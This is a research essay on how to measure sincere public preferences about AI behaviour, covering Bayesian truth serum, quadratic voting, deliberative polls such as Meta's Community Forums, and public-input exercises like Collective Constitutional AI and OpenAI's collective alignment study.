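The Bayesian truth serum pays respondents for sincerity but doesn't remove their other motives. Suppose a respondent expects an honest answer to earn her 25 cents more than an exaggerated one, but thinks exaggerating has a 1 in 200 chance of producing a policy worth $100 to her. That chance is worth 50 cents, so she does better to exaggerate. Weaver and Prelec state that the payment must outweigh such gains, and they chose their payments accordingly. In their first experiment, the expected prize for honesty was $8.33, about twice what a typical participant in the serum group could have gained by claiming to recognise everything.

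A researcher running a public consultation cannot make that calculation, because she doesn't know how much each respondent cares about the policy or how much influence they think they have. A generous bonus would probably outweigh the mild wishes of most respondents in a survey of thousands, but it would do little to stop an organised campaign whose members care far more about the result than the bonus.

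Widespread exaggeration can also make the serum reward the wrong answers. Weaver and Prelec calculated scores for participants who earned 10 cents an item and had never heard of the serum. Among them, claiming to recognise an invented item scored +0.23 on average, while honestly denying it scored +0.08. The false claims scored higher because people had exaggerated more than the group forecast. If most respondents to a survey on AI values overstated their wish for impartiality and did not expect others to do the same, the serum would reward the overstatement.

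Bayesian truth serum does not change how respondents interpret the question. Someone who reads "should" as a question about society can honestly report society's view and still earn the bonus. Someone with a conditional preference can also answer honestly but has nowhere to state the condition.

### Making strong answers expensive

Ordinary rating scales let people give every issue the top score without giving anything up. Quadratic voting discourages this by giving each respondent a fixed number of credits to spend on votes for or against several proposals. Casting v votes on one proposal takes v² credits, so the first vote takes 1 credit, the second takes 3 more, and the tenth takes 19 more. With 100 credits, a respondent can cast ten votes on one proposal or five on each of four.

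The credits she needs rise with the square of the votes she casts on an issue, which gives her a reason to spread her votes in proportion to how much she cares. If privacy matters three times as much to her as an assistant's tone of voice, she gets the most from her credits by casting three times as many votes on privacy. In two experiments published in 2021, Ti-Chung Cheng and colleagues found that quadratic surveys with enough credits came closer than ordinary rating scales to the choices people made when those choices had real consequences.

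This makes quadratic voting useful against uniform exaggeration, whether deliberate or not. It doesn't make people honest about which side they are on, and it gives them a new reason to consider how others will vote. If votes decide the outcome, the value of a vote to a respondent depends on how much she cares about the proposal and how likely her vote is to change the result. Suppose she cares equally about privacy and impartiality, but thinks the vote on impartiality is five times as likely to be close. She should then cast five votes on impartiality for every one on privacy. A developer reading the result would conclude that impartiality mattered five times as much to her.

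She would have no such reason if the survey's results could not affect anything, but she would also have little reason to spend her credits carefully. Credits also have no value outside the survey, and everyone gets the same number however much they care about the proposals, so the method is much better at comparing issues for one person than at comparing people. A respondent who wants to look good can also still spend her credits on votes that make her look good.

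### Choices that cost something

People can also show how much they want something by paying for it. A researcher could ask participants the most they would pay to use an impartial assistant instead of a loyal one for a month. A computer then draws a random price. If the price is no higher than a participant's limit, she pays that price and switches. Otherwise, she keeps the loyal assistant and her money.

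She does best to state her true limit, because it determines whether she buys, not the price. If switching is worth $6 to her and she says $9, she may have to pay $8 for it. If she says $3, she may miss the chance to switch for $5. Participants who prefer the loyal assistant could say how much they would have to be paid to accept the impartial one. Researchers could also see who keeps a paid assistant after a free trial, but this test is cruder because some people pay only because they forget to cancel.

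Weaver and Prelec's last experiment shows how much difference real costs can make. Participants voted on whether everyone in their group should give $4 to the US National Endowment for the Arts. If the majority voted no, each person kept the $4.

| | Voted to donate |
|---|---|
| The result was binding | 44% |
| The vote was hypothetical | 76% |
| Hypothetical, with the serum | 47% |
| Hypothetical, with the serum and practice in using it | 50% |

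The serum brought hypothetical votes close to the binding ones, which is the best evidence that it could improve a survey about public policy. But only 114 people took part across the four groups, so the true difference between the binding vote and the hypothetical vote with the serum could plausibly be as large as about 25 points in either direction.

This vote suits AI values better than a purchase does. A person who refuses to pay for an impartial assistant may still sincerely want everyone to have one, as many people did with self-driving cars. A binding choice for a whole group measures that wish directly. A researcher could give 100 people the same assistant for a month, chosen by one participant picked at random. That participant's answer alone would decide for everyone, which comes close to the definition of a sincere answer. The harvesting game did something similar, with and without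 its veil of ignorance, but it lasted a few minutes and only a small bonus was at stake.

Even choices that cost people money need interpreting. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, calls the task of working backwards from behaviour to what a person wants the inversion problem. In its example, a smart pantry records someone eating Doritos whenever they are available and infers that she prefers them, although she might want to eat better. Habit and tiredness also affect which assistant people choose, as does wealth, because $6 means much less to a rich participant than to a poor one. A month with an assistant is also too short to show what life would be like if everyone had one.

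### One experiment for all five readings

Each of these methods deals with one or two distortions. A researcher who wants to know which of the five readings best explains support for an impartial AI could instead vary three features of the same survey. Respondents would rate how impartial an AI assistant should be on the earlier scale from 0 to 10. The researcher would randomly assign:

- the wording, which asks for the respondent's own view, for society's view, or simply what the AI "should" do
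- whether the answer counts, meaning that a developer has promised to set its assistant to the average of the answers that do
- whether respondents first see how other people answered an earlier survey that asked for their own views

This gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 versions. The "own view" wording should not mention society, because that might prompt people to show independence. The promise to use the answers has to be genuine. Every version should also say that the rule will govern only this developer's assistants and that other companies' customers will still be free to choose, so that people with conditional preferences all face the same situation.

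The predictions below assume that people overestimate how selfish others are, so the earlier results come as good news. They also assume that people who overstate their support for impartiality want a mild form of it and exaggerate to offset others' selfish answers.

| Reading | Asking for her own view instead of what the AI "should" do | Making the answer count | Showing her others' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
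| Sincere wish | No change | No change | No change |
| Overstatement | No change | Raises her answer | Lowers it, but only if the answer counts |
| Conditional preference | No change | No change | Raises it under both wordings |
| Report of society's view | Moves her answer to her own view | Little change | Raises it under "should", but not under "own view" |
| Socially desirable reply | Little change | Lowers it, because looking good now has a price | Little change, or a slight rise |

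Answers to the "society" wording are a benchmark for the "should" answers, as they were in the self-driving car experiment. They also show whether people believed the earlier results, because anyone who did should change her answer about what society thinks.

If making answers count leads overstaters to raise theirs and people who want to look good to lower theirs by the same amount, the two effects could cancel out in the average. The researcher can still detect the overstaters, because seeing others' answers makes them exaggerate less, but only when their own answers count. It would be harder to identify respondents whose own views change when they learn what others think, since they would look like conditional cooperators. Asking respondents what they would want if the others changed their minds could separate the two groups.

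The researcher shouldn't use Bayesian truth serum to pay these respondents, because half of them would already have seen how opinion divides, and that is one of the conditions under which the method stops favouring honest answers. The researcher should instead pay for guesses about others, and only from people who haven't seen the earlier results and have already given their own answers. Those guesses would show whether people were as pessimistic as assumed in the table.

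### How many people it would need

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² = 15.7 ÷ d²

people in each. An effect of 0.2 standard deviations is a reasonable target. If a quarter of respondents are overstaters and each of them moves by 0.8 standard deviations when the answer counts, the average moves by 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. The formula then gives about 392 people per group, or roughly 785 in all, to find out whether making answers count changes them. Neville and Williams planned for an effect of similar size and calculated that they needed 787 people for their three groups.

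The predictions that separate the readings take more respondents to test, because they concern a difference between two differences. To identify overstaters, the researcher has to compare the effect of others' answers when the respondent's own answer counts with the effect when it doesn't. If one effect is 0.2 and the other is zero, this comparison takes four times as many people, or about 3,140 across the "own view" and "should" wordings. The test for people reporting society's view uses the same respondents and needs the same number. Adding the third wording brings the total to about 4,700, or 392 for each of the 12 versions.

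That figure is for a single test. If the researcher runs five tests and adjusts the significance level to keep the overall risk of a false positive at 5%, she needs about 7,000 people, or nearly 7,800 if she expects to exclude a tenth of them for careless answers. An exercise with about 1,000 participants, like OpenAI's, could detect that people answer differently when their answers count, but it would probably be too small to show why.

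## What do group discussion and deliberative polling do to stated preferences?

In the survey methods described so far, people answer alone. Some AI companies have asked members of the public to discuss how AI should behave and recorded their opinions before and after. Discussion may help people work out what they would want if the decision were theirs, but it may also teach them what the group wants to hear.

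### How groups change people's answers

In 1955 the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished two reasons for following a group. Informational influence means treating what others say as evidence. For example, someone who has never thought about AI assistants negotiating rents may change her mind after hearing a good argument from a tenant. Normative influence, which is what people usually mean by conformity, means going along with others to be accepted by them.

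In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, students judged which of three lines matched another line after several actors had given the same wrong answer aloud. The students repeated the wrong answer about 37% of the time, although people working alone almost never made a mistake. When Asch let them write their answers privately, the figure fell by about two-thirds, so most of those who had gone along with the group had probably not been persuaded. Persuasion is harder to separate from conformity when people discuss AI values, because no one can check the right answer by looking.

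Groups can also polarise, with members moving further in the direction they already leaned. David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie reported an example in 2007. They put 63 people in Colorado into ten small groups, five of liberals from Boulder and five of conservatives from Colorado Springs. The groups discussed three political issues, including whether the United States should sign a treaty on global warming, and tried to agree on an answer to each. Participants also rated their own agreement privately, on a ten-point scale, before and after the discussion.

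| | Average agreement before | Average agreement after |
|---|---|---|
| Boulder | 9.2 | 9.4 |
| Colorado Springs | 5.1 | 3.0 |

The gap between the cities grew from about 4 points to more than 6. One explanation is that people in a like-minded group mostly hear arguments for the side they already favour. Another is that people at first understate views they expect the group to find extreme. For example, someone who wants a very impartial AI might ask for a mildly impartial one until she learns that everyone else agrees with her. Her answer would then become both more extreme and more sincere.

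In some games, groups behave more selfishly than individuals. Chester Insko and colleagues tested this in 1987 with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side earns more by competing, whatever the other side does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both compete. Individuals playing against individuals competed about 7% of the time. Groups of three that had to agree on each choice competed about 36% of the time when they played against other groups. Researchers have attributed the difference to greed, since group members can encourage each other to take more and share the blame, and to fear, since people expect a rival group to be less trustworthy than a single person.

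The evidence is less consistent when nobody is competing. In the dictator game, Timothy Cason and Vai-Lam Mui found in 1997 that teams gave away more than individuals did. Wolfgang Luhan, Martin Kocher and Matthias Sutter found the opposite in 2009. They also found that the most selfish member of a team had the most influence on what it gave.

These results suggest that a tenants' association choosing an AI to negotiate with landlords might want a more loyal one than its members would choose separately. A public forum usually faces no rival group and doesn't have to reach a joint decision, so the risk of such a shift is smaller there.

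### How a deliberative poll works

The political scientist James Fishkin designed the deliberative poll to gain the benefits of discussion while limiting these distortions. He began work on it in the late 1980s and ran the first one in Britain in 1994, according to *Can deliberation save democracy?* (Bzdek, 2026). The table shows what each part of the design protects against.

| Step | What happens | What it guards against |
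|---|---|---|
| Random sample | A polling firm questions a cross-section of the public and invites people to take part | Campaigners and enthusiasts filling the room |
| Balanced briefing | Advisers with different views check a summary of the arguments for and against each proposal | Uninformed answers, and groups that hear only one side |
| Moderated small groups | Organisers mix people with different views, and a moderator shares out speaking time without seeking agreement | Polarisation, domination by confident speakers and pressure to reach a consensus |
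| Questions to experts | Each group chooses questions, which a panel of competing experts answers | Mistakes and rumours that spread during discussion |
| Confidential questionnaires | Participants answer the same questions privately before and after | Conformity, and answers meant to please the group |
| Control group | Similar people complete both questionnaires without taking part | Mistaking the effect of news, or of answering twice, for the effect of the event |

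None of these steps guards against strategic answers. Participants spend hours learning what others think, and the organisers often tell them that the results will influence policy. Both make it easier for participants to see how exaggerating might help. In the Borda count experiment described earlier, participants manipulated the vote much more once they could see how others had voted. A confidential questionnaire also gives participants who exaggerate the same privacy as everyone else.

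It does not remove social desirability bias either. A participant who has spent a weekend hearing that a decent person would want an impartial AI may say she wants one so that she can see herself as decent, even if nobody will read her answer.

### Do the safeguards work?

For Fishkin's poll *America in One Room*, 523 Americans met in Dallas in September 2019 to discuss immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. Bzdek reports that Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals that most divided them, and significantly closer on 19. Republican support for forcing undocumented immigrants to return to their home countries fell from 79% to 40%. Democratic support for giving every newborn a government bond fell from 62% to 21% after participants discussed what it would cost.

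In Colorado, discussion had pushed liberals and conservatives further apart. The groups there were like-minded and had no briefing or experts, while those in Dallas were mixed and had both. But good arguments may not be the only reason the parties moved towards each other in Dallas, since a Republican who conforms to a mixed group will also move towards the Democrats.

Robert Luskin, Gaurav Sood, James Fishkin and Kyu Hahn looked for distortions more systematically in *Deliberative Distortions?* (2022). They examined 21 deliberative polls, which gave them 2,601 combinations of a small group and an issue. For each combination they asked three questions:

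- Did the members' opinions become more alike?
- Did the group's average move towards the nearer end of the scale, as it would if the group polarised?
- Did the average move towards the opinions that socially advantaged members, such as men or the better educated, had held at the start?

The researchers found that discussion did not strongly or routinely make opinions more alike, make groups more extreme, or move groups toward the views of their advantaged members. Opinions became very slightly more alike, but groups tended, if anything, to become more moderate and to move away from those members' views.

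This is good evidence that deliberative polls avoid the worst effects of unstructured discussion, although Fishkin was testing his own method. It is weaker evidence that they avoid pressure from other sources. If a briefing or an expert panel pushed every group in the same direction, that might not count as polarisation or domination. The influence of one eloquent participant who was not from an advantaged group might not count either.

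To isolate the effect of discussion, Cynthia Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues ran an experiment within a deliberative poll in New Haven, Connecticut. Half the participants discussed sharing tax revenue between towns first and expanding the local airport second, while the other half did the reverse. The researchers measured opinions halfway through so they could compare people who had discussed an issue with people who had only prepared to discuss it. They reported in 2010 that discussion had a much larger effect on opinions about revenue sharing, which few people had thought about, than on opinions about the airport, which was a familiar local controversy. Most people have thought little about how impartial an AI should be, so discussion will probably have a large effect on their answers too.

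### Agreeing on what the disagreement is about

Discussion may help people see an issue in the same terms even if they still disagree about it. Christian List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean tested this in 2013 by measuring how closely people's rankings fit a single dimension. This matters because taking the median removes the incentive to misreport preferences only if everyone has one ideal point on a shared scale.

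Suppose people rank three assistants: one that is loyal to its owner, one that is mildly loyal and one that is impartial. If everyone places the assistants on a line in that order, nobody should rank the mildly loyal one last, since it lies between the other two. More generally, a ranking of three options fits a line unless it puts the middle option last. The researchers looked for the arrangement that fitted the largest share of people. With three options, this share is

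1 − (smallest share of people who rank any one option last).

If 40% of people rank the loyal assistant last, 35% the impartial one and 25% the mildly loyal one, the best arrangement puts the mildly loyal one in the middle and fits the 75% who don't rank it last. If discussion reduces that 25% to 15%, the fit rises to 85%. The fit is always at least two-thirds, because the smallest of three shares that add up to 100% cannot exceed a third.

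List and colleagues found that people's rankings of the options came closer to fitting a single dimension after deliberation. The shift was larger on less familiar issues and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. People did not generally agree more about which option was best, so growing agreement does not explain the shift.

The median could therefore be safer for a developer to use after a deliberative poll than before one. But the briefing might also have taught participants which dimension to judge on. If it presents AI assistants on a scale from "loyal" to "impartial", people may learn to rank them that way even if they would otherwise have cared more about privacy or honesty.

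### Stanford's polls on AI

Fishkin now directs Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which has run several of these polls on AI. Meta calls the ones it organises with the lab Community Forums.

| Date | Subject | Countries | Participants | Companies involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | How chatbots should treat users | Brazil, Germany, Spain, United States | 1,545 | Meta |
| October 2024 | How AI agents should personalise their help | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | 887 | Meta |
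| October 2025 | Proposals in Colorado's law on automated decisions | United States, with a separate Colorado sample | 202 and 52 | None |
| November 2025 | What AI agents should be allowed to do | India, United States | 503 | Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal |
| November 2025 | Privacy and rules for wearable devices | India, United States | 550 | Meta |

In the 2023 poll described in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024), participants considered 38 proposals over a weekend of video calls. Software managed the speaking queue, encouraged quiet participants to contribute and intervened if anyone was uncivil. A control group of 1,108 people completed only the questionnaires.

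Participants rated most proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support). To estimate the effect of taking part, the researchers subtracted the control group's change from the participants' change. The table shows the largest effect in each country.

| Country | Proposal | Participants | Control group | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Use past conversations without telling the user | 5.08 → 4.02 | 5.75 → 5.85 | −1.15 |
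| Germany | Rely mainly on sources from the user's national organisations | 5.32 → 5.80 | 6.02 → 5.49 | +1.01 |
| Spain | Use past conversations if the user knows and can delete them | 7.32 → 8.15 | 7.33 → 7.17 | +0.99 |
| United States | Use past conversations without telling the user | 5.11 → 4.15 | 5.14 → 4.77 | −0.60 |

Most effects were smaller. The researchers compared 36 proposals in each of the four countries, and 30 of the 144 comparisons were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about seven. The researchers point out that an opinion that does not change during the discussion is also a considered one.

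Without the control group, some shifts in opinion could have been mistaken for effects of the discussion. In Brazil, support for letting chatbots respond to users' emotional cues, provided users are informed, rose by 0.48 points among participants and by 0.49 in the control group, which had no discussion. In the United States, support for using conversations without telling the user also fell in the control group, by more than a third as much as it did among participants.

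The German result is less secure than it looks. Before the event, participants and the control group differed significantly on 13 of the 36 proposals, when chance would produce about two. On one of the 13, national sources, the participants started low and rose, while the control group started high and fell. If some of the initial gap was due to chance, it would have narrowed at the second survey without any discussion, and the formula would count that narrowing as an effect of the event.

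The samples were also not truly random. The polling firm YouGov recruited from panels that people had chosen to join and interviewed about 16,300 people, of whom about 5,500 were interested in taking part. Only 39% of those invited to the event attended and completed the final survey, while 74% of the control group completed theirs, which only required filling in another questionnaire. Weighting the results by age, gender and education does not correct for other traits that make people willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots.

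### What changed besides the average

Support for a position can rise without an equal number of opponents changing sides. In Spain, the share of participants who wanted chatbots to be humanlike rose from 37.7% to 53.7%. The share who did not want this fell by 7.9 points, the share in the middle by 2.4, and the share who answered "don't know" by 5.7. Some of the 16-point increase may therefore have come from people who formed an opinion during the event.

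Some participants learned relevant facts. In Germany, Spain and the United States, the share who could say what it means for a chatbot to "hallucinate", or present false information as fact, rose by 16 to 21 percentage points. Chang and colleagues found that correct answers tended to replace "don't know" answers, so participants seem to have gained knowledge more than they corrected false beliefs.

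The share of participants who had used ChatGPT or a similar tool rose by 7 to 12 percentage points in each country between the two surveys. Some opinions may have changed because of what people saw a chatbot do, not because of the discussion.

One proposal would let people use a chatbot's help in their relationships without telling the other person, which is close to the question of whether an AI should favour its user over someone else. In Brazil, taking part lowered support by 0.73 points. In Germany, the estimated effect was an increase of 0.45 points, but only because support fell more in the control group than among participants. The effects in Spain and the United States could be due to chance. The poll therefore provides no sign that discussion generally made people more or less selfish.

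### The newer polls

The 2024 forum moved on to AI agents, which can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* reports that participants supported agents that remember past conversations, adapt to local culture and respond to emotional cues. Participants consistently preferred versions that kept users informed and in control.

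In the industry-wide forum of November 2025, participants favoured AI agents for repetitive and low-risk tasks but were cautious about medical and financial ones. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, they became open to riskier uses if there were safeguards, such as user approval before an agent completes an action. Meta reports that they preferred agents to learn about a user's culture by asking the user rather than inferring it from location or language.

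The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's poll on Colorado's law took its proposals from legislation instead of a company's plans. Participants discussed software that makes decisions about work, health care and housing, and the legal duties of the firms that develop or use it, according to the lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. A June 2026 report by the lab covers 319 Americans who discussed AI wearables, including how companies should share data and what role government should play (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026).

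Many of these answers are conditional, which ordinary survey questions rarely allow. In the 2023 poll, only 34% of Americans ended up supporting the use of past conversations without telling the user, but 75% supported it if the user was informed. These conditions concern what a company does, but organisers could use the same format for conditions about other people, asking whether participants would accept an impartial AI if other companies' assistants were impartial too, and if they were not.

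### Who chooses the questions?

Companies have considerable control over what the public discusses. Meta helped pay for and organise its forums, selected the four countries for the 2023 poll and uses its own criteria to decide which topics are suitable. In the industry-wide forum, the public considered questions that AI companies were already facing. Revel and Pénigaud observe that even a well-informed participant in a deliberative poll must choose from options written by someone else. (Revel now works at Meta, though she began the paper before joining.) Someone who thinks a chatbot should not collect personal data at all can oppose every proposal for using that data but cannot add a proposal of her own.

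The organisers' main reply is that outsiders check the materials. Several academics and non-profit groups, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, reviewed the 2025 briefings, and some of them also answered participants' questions. Participants can raise neglected issues with the experts. These checks make the discussion fairer but do not give participants control over the final questionnaire.

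A sponsor might also benefit from the event itself. In all four countries in 2023, the share of participants who thought that AI had a positive impact rose by 4 to 9 percentage points after the event, which would worry anyone who suspects a technology company of using a public consultation as advertising. But participants also became more likely to agree that chatbots reproduce biases in their training data, by over 11 points in Spain and the United States. They also turned against using conversations without telling people, which was inconvenient for a company that might want to do so.

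The political theorist Lynn Sanders raised a different objection in 1997, arguing that deliberation favours people who already know how to speak in the calm, orderly style that others take seriously. Equal speaking time doesn't give people equal influence if the group ignores some of them. Luskin and colleagues' study weakens this objection but does not fully answer it. Average opinions did not drift towards those of advantaged groups, but members of these groups might still influence which reasons others accept without winning them over to the groups' original opinions.

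Even after a perfectly run poll, the rest of the country may dislike an AI that follows the participants' advice, because only the participants have read the briefing. Fishkin accepts this because he aims to find out what people would think under better conditions. Whether companies should act on the result is a separate question. Meta says that an earlier forum, on bullying in virtual reality, contributed directly to its decision to offer creators an automatic speech detection tool. It has also promised to tell participants what it does with their advice, and it supports independent researchers examining the data.

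### Judging political video alone and in groups

Stanford's polls compare people's answers before and after a whole event. In *Aligning AI with Public Values*, presented in 2025 at the AI ethics conference AIES, Sharma, Potter and colleagues looked more closely at what people say alone and in a group. They asked 114 Americans how AI models should interpret political video. Each participant saw GPT-4's description of a six-minute clip from a 2020 presidential debate, discussed it with the model and then discussed it with other participants.

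In both settings, people wanted the model to notice the speakers' emotions, understand what was happening between them and check their claims. When people talked to the AI alone, they began more positively and proposed specific changes, such as putting the two candidates' arguments side by side. The group discussions began with criticism and debate, and participants made longer arguments. Balancing facts against bias, and detail against brevity, came up as themes only in the groups.

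This could mean that groups help people notice difficult trade-offs, that people are more polite to an AI when commenting on its work, or that they had more to say by the time they reached the group. Everyone talked to the AI first, so the study cannot distinguish these explanations. The researchers also identified themes in the conversations but did not measure each participant's preferences before and after the group discussion, so it is not clear whether anyone changed their mind.

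At the end, participants voted on four options for improving the model. The researchers randomly assigned them to quadratic voting or to a simpler system in which people divide their votes as they like. Within each system, members of some groups had equal voting power, while in other groups a fifth of the people held 80% of it. Asking for more specific facts was the most popular option in all four versions, with 33% to 43% of participants' votes on average. Analysing the speakers' emotions came second, with 24% to 31%.

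Sharma and colleagues conclude that the voting system significantly influenced the results, but the vote figures are weaker evidence of this than the paper suggests. With quadratic voting, the option of more facts received 43% when power was equal and 33% when it was not. With about 30 people in each group, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. The effect on how people felt about the process was clearer. Participants who used quadratic voting were more confident that the process would not produce an unexpected result, as were those with equal power. Some still doubted that a company would ever put their decisions into practice.

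### What a before-and-after shift can show

When a deliberative poll has a good control group, and participants' opinions change differently from the control group's, that is evidence that taking part affected their opinions. The new answers are considered in the sense that participants have encountered the main arguments and had time to think. But the event combines reading, talking, hearing experts and learning what others think, and the average shift does not show which of these caused it.

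*Cosmos Institute's AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* uses opinion changes from four deliberative polls, with 2,460 participants in all, as a benchmark for judging the influence of AI models. It explicitly assumes that the changes came mainly from new information, reflection and discussion. That assumption is reasonable for polls with strong safeguards, but the polls do not test it.

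If average support for an impartial AI rises from 5 to 7 on a 0-to-10 scale after discussion, the same two-point rise could have several causes. Participants may have found a new argument convincing. They may have discovered that other people are less selfish than they had feared, so that those with conditional preferences now feel able to accept impartiality. They may have learned only that the group admires this answer. Or some participants may have understated their support before the discussion and no longer saw a need to.

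Discussion is also an unreliable way to correct beliefs about others. Suppose 70% of the public wants an impartial AI and organisers form groups of ten at random. About one participant in ten will be in a group where most of the other nine people do not want one. That participant may leave with a less accurate picture of the public than she arrived with, even if everybody spoke honestly.

Organisers could learn much more by asking participants, before and after the discussion, what share of the public they think would want an impartial AI. If support rose mainly among people whose guesses had changed, corrected beliefs about others would be a likely explanation, but not a certain one, because someone who changes her own mind may start to assume that others agree with her.

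Random assignment would provide a stronger test. One group could take part in the full event, a second could receive only the briefing, and a third could see only how a representative sample had answered before any discussion. If the briefing alone produced most of the shift, information was probably responsible. If seeing the sample's answers produced most of it, people probably changed their answers because of what they learned about others, although some may have done so to fit in. If only the full event changed opinions, the researchers would still have to separate the effect of good arguments from that of social pressure. Surveying everyone again several months later would help, because people should have less reason to please a group they no longer meet.

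## What did public input exercises on AI behaviour measure?

Companies and researchers have run several exercises asking members of the public how AI systems should behave. Whether the results reflect people's own views depends on whose views the organisers asked for, whether participants thought their answers would count, whether they could see other people's answers, and how the organisers combined the responses.

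### Writing a constitution in Polis

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran Collective Constitutional AI in 2023. It gave participants the clearest reason of any of these exercises to think they had influence, since they knew they were writing rules for a chatbot. The researchers also wrote in the instructions that they wanted their AI to behave in line with the public's values.

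That addition may have changed which question some people thought they were answering. A participant who reads that the AI should match the public's values can reasonably vote for what she thinks the public wants. She wouldn't learn otherwise from the statements she votes on, because they typically begin "The AI should", which some people take as a question about society.

Participants voted in Polis, an online tool in which people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own for others to vote on. Huang and colleagues supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing principles. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before they could write one. This cut down on duplicates and nonsense, but it also meant that everyone read other people's suggestions first and could borrow from them.

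Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed statements that were duplicates, hateful, incomprehensible or irrelevant, which left 275. They counted "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because the model had no means of reporting anything. After the vote, they merged similar statements by hand. For example, they combined a statement asking for thoughtful and truthful answers with one asking for honest information, and nobody had voted on the resulting principle about being thoughtful, truthful and honest. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that each of these choices affects how well the final principles represent the public.

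### Could a bloc get a statement through?

Polis places participants on a two-dimensional map so that people who vote alike are close together, then divides the map into clusters. In this case it found two clusters, and the researchers scored each statement by multiplying the clusters' estimated rates of agreement.

The table shows how a bloc could affect that score. It uses invented votes from two groups of 100 people and the actual cut-off of 0.723. It assumes the bloc's votes don't change which group each person belongs to.

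| | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Score | Included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1, honest votes | 95% | 70% | 0.665 | No |
| Five opponents in group A switch to "agree" | 100% | 70% | 0.700 | No |
| Seven opponents in group B switch to "agree" | 95% | 77% | 0.732 | Yes |
| Statement 2, honest votes | 90% | 90% | 0.810 | Yes |
| Ten supporters in group B switch to "disagree" | 90% | 80% | 0.720 | No |

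Neither group can push through a statement that the other dislikes. Even if everyone in group A agrees, the statement needs agreement from 72.3% of group B. Blocking a statement is much easier, since ten people out of 200 can keep out a principle that 90% of participants honestly support. Under a simple majority vote, those ten people would make no difference.

A bloc in the real exercise would have needed more members than this, because each participant voted on only about 38 of the 275 statements, or roughly one in seven. If Polis had shown statements at random, a bloc would have needed about 70 members for ten of them to see a given statement. A survey company recruited the participants to match the US adult population, so a campaign would have struggled to get 70 people into the exercise.

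An individual has a less obvious reason to vote insincerely. The researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution, then worked down the list of public statements from the highest score until they had 95 ideas too, which put the cut-off at 0.723. Statements therefore competed for places, so someone who cared a great deal about privacy could help a privacy statement by voting against others she mildly liked. Few participants can have worked this out, because they would have had to know the selection rule.

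### What the public's principles looked like

About half of the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described good behaviour to aim for than bad behaviour to avoid. "Impartiality" mostly meant presenting all sides of a question, not weighing a stranger's interests as heavily as the user's, so the result provides little evidence about whether Americans want an AI to weigh those interests equally.

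Huang and colleagues then trained one model on each constitution. The public's model showed less social bias than the company's model on all nine dimensions of a standard test. But on a test that compares a model's answers to opinion polls with Americans' answers, it matched every political group 2 to 3 percentage points less closely than the company's model did. The researchers think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often. People who want a neutral AI don't want it to express their opinions, so a developer can't judge whether a model follows the public's wishes by checking whether it shares the public's opinions.

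### OpenAI asked for two rankings

In OpenAI's collective alignment study, people in 19 countries each ranked chatbot replies to up to 20 prompts. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026), which uses the released data to test voting rules, reports that participants ranked the replies once by personal preference and once by what they thought would be best for the world overall. *Collective Constitutional AI*, by contrast, had left it unclear whose view participants should give.

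In describing how it used the answers, OpenAI mentions only the personal ranking. The company had a language model rank the same replies according to the Model Spec and found that participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and language models turned these disagreements into proposed changes, which OpenAI then reviewed internally. OpenAI did not check with participants that the final proposals matched what they had meant.

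During that review, staff weighed these preferences against social risks such as mass manipulation. Participants had also ranked every set of replies with the world in mind, and those rankings would have been an obvious source for the public's own view of such risks.

No one appears to have published a count of how often the two rankings differ, although the data contain 18,384 pairs. Two prompts that the same 14 people judged give a rough idea. One asked whether people should stop eating beef, and the other asked for a scene in which a villain uses an ethnic slur.

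| | Same ranking both times | Different rankings | Different single favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beef | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Slur | 8 | 6 | 1 |

Of the 12 pairs that differed, seven did so only because the participant tied options in one ranking that they had separated in the other. Five people gave different rankings on both prompts and seven on neither, so some participants may routinely distinguish the two questions while others don't. But 28 pairs are far too few to estimate how often rankings differ across the whole dataset, and neither prompt sets the user's interests against a stranger's as a negotiation would.

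The similarity may also come from the procedure. Participants ranked the replies for themselves, explained why, and then immediately ranked the same replies for the world. Some explained both rankings in almost the same words. They may have thought that the reply they liked was best for everyone, or they may have repeated themselves to get to the next prompt sooner. An experimenter could find out more by asking each question to a different group of people.

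The participants' explanations also suggest that some of them answered the second question by predicting what other people would like, although it asked them to judge what would be good for others. One participant liked the cruelest villain herself but ranked a fuller, milder scene first for the world, explaining in Spanish that most of the world would probably like it more. If many participants read the question this way, a gap between their two rankings would reflect both how unusual they thought their own tastes were and how willing they were to set those tastes aside.

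### A scoring rule that rewards strong ratings

OpenAI's participants also rated criteria for a good reply, such as citing evidence or avoiding stereotypes, from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this). Each saw six ready-made criteria per prompt and could add others. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, combined these ratings into a score for comparing models. In the fuller of their two versions, a criterion's weight is

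average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4).

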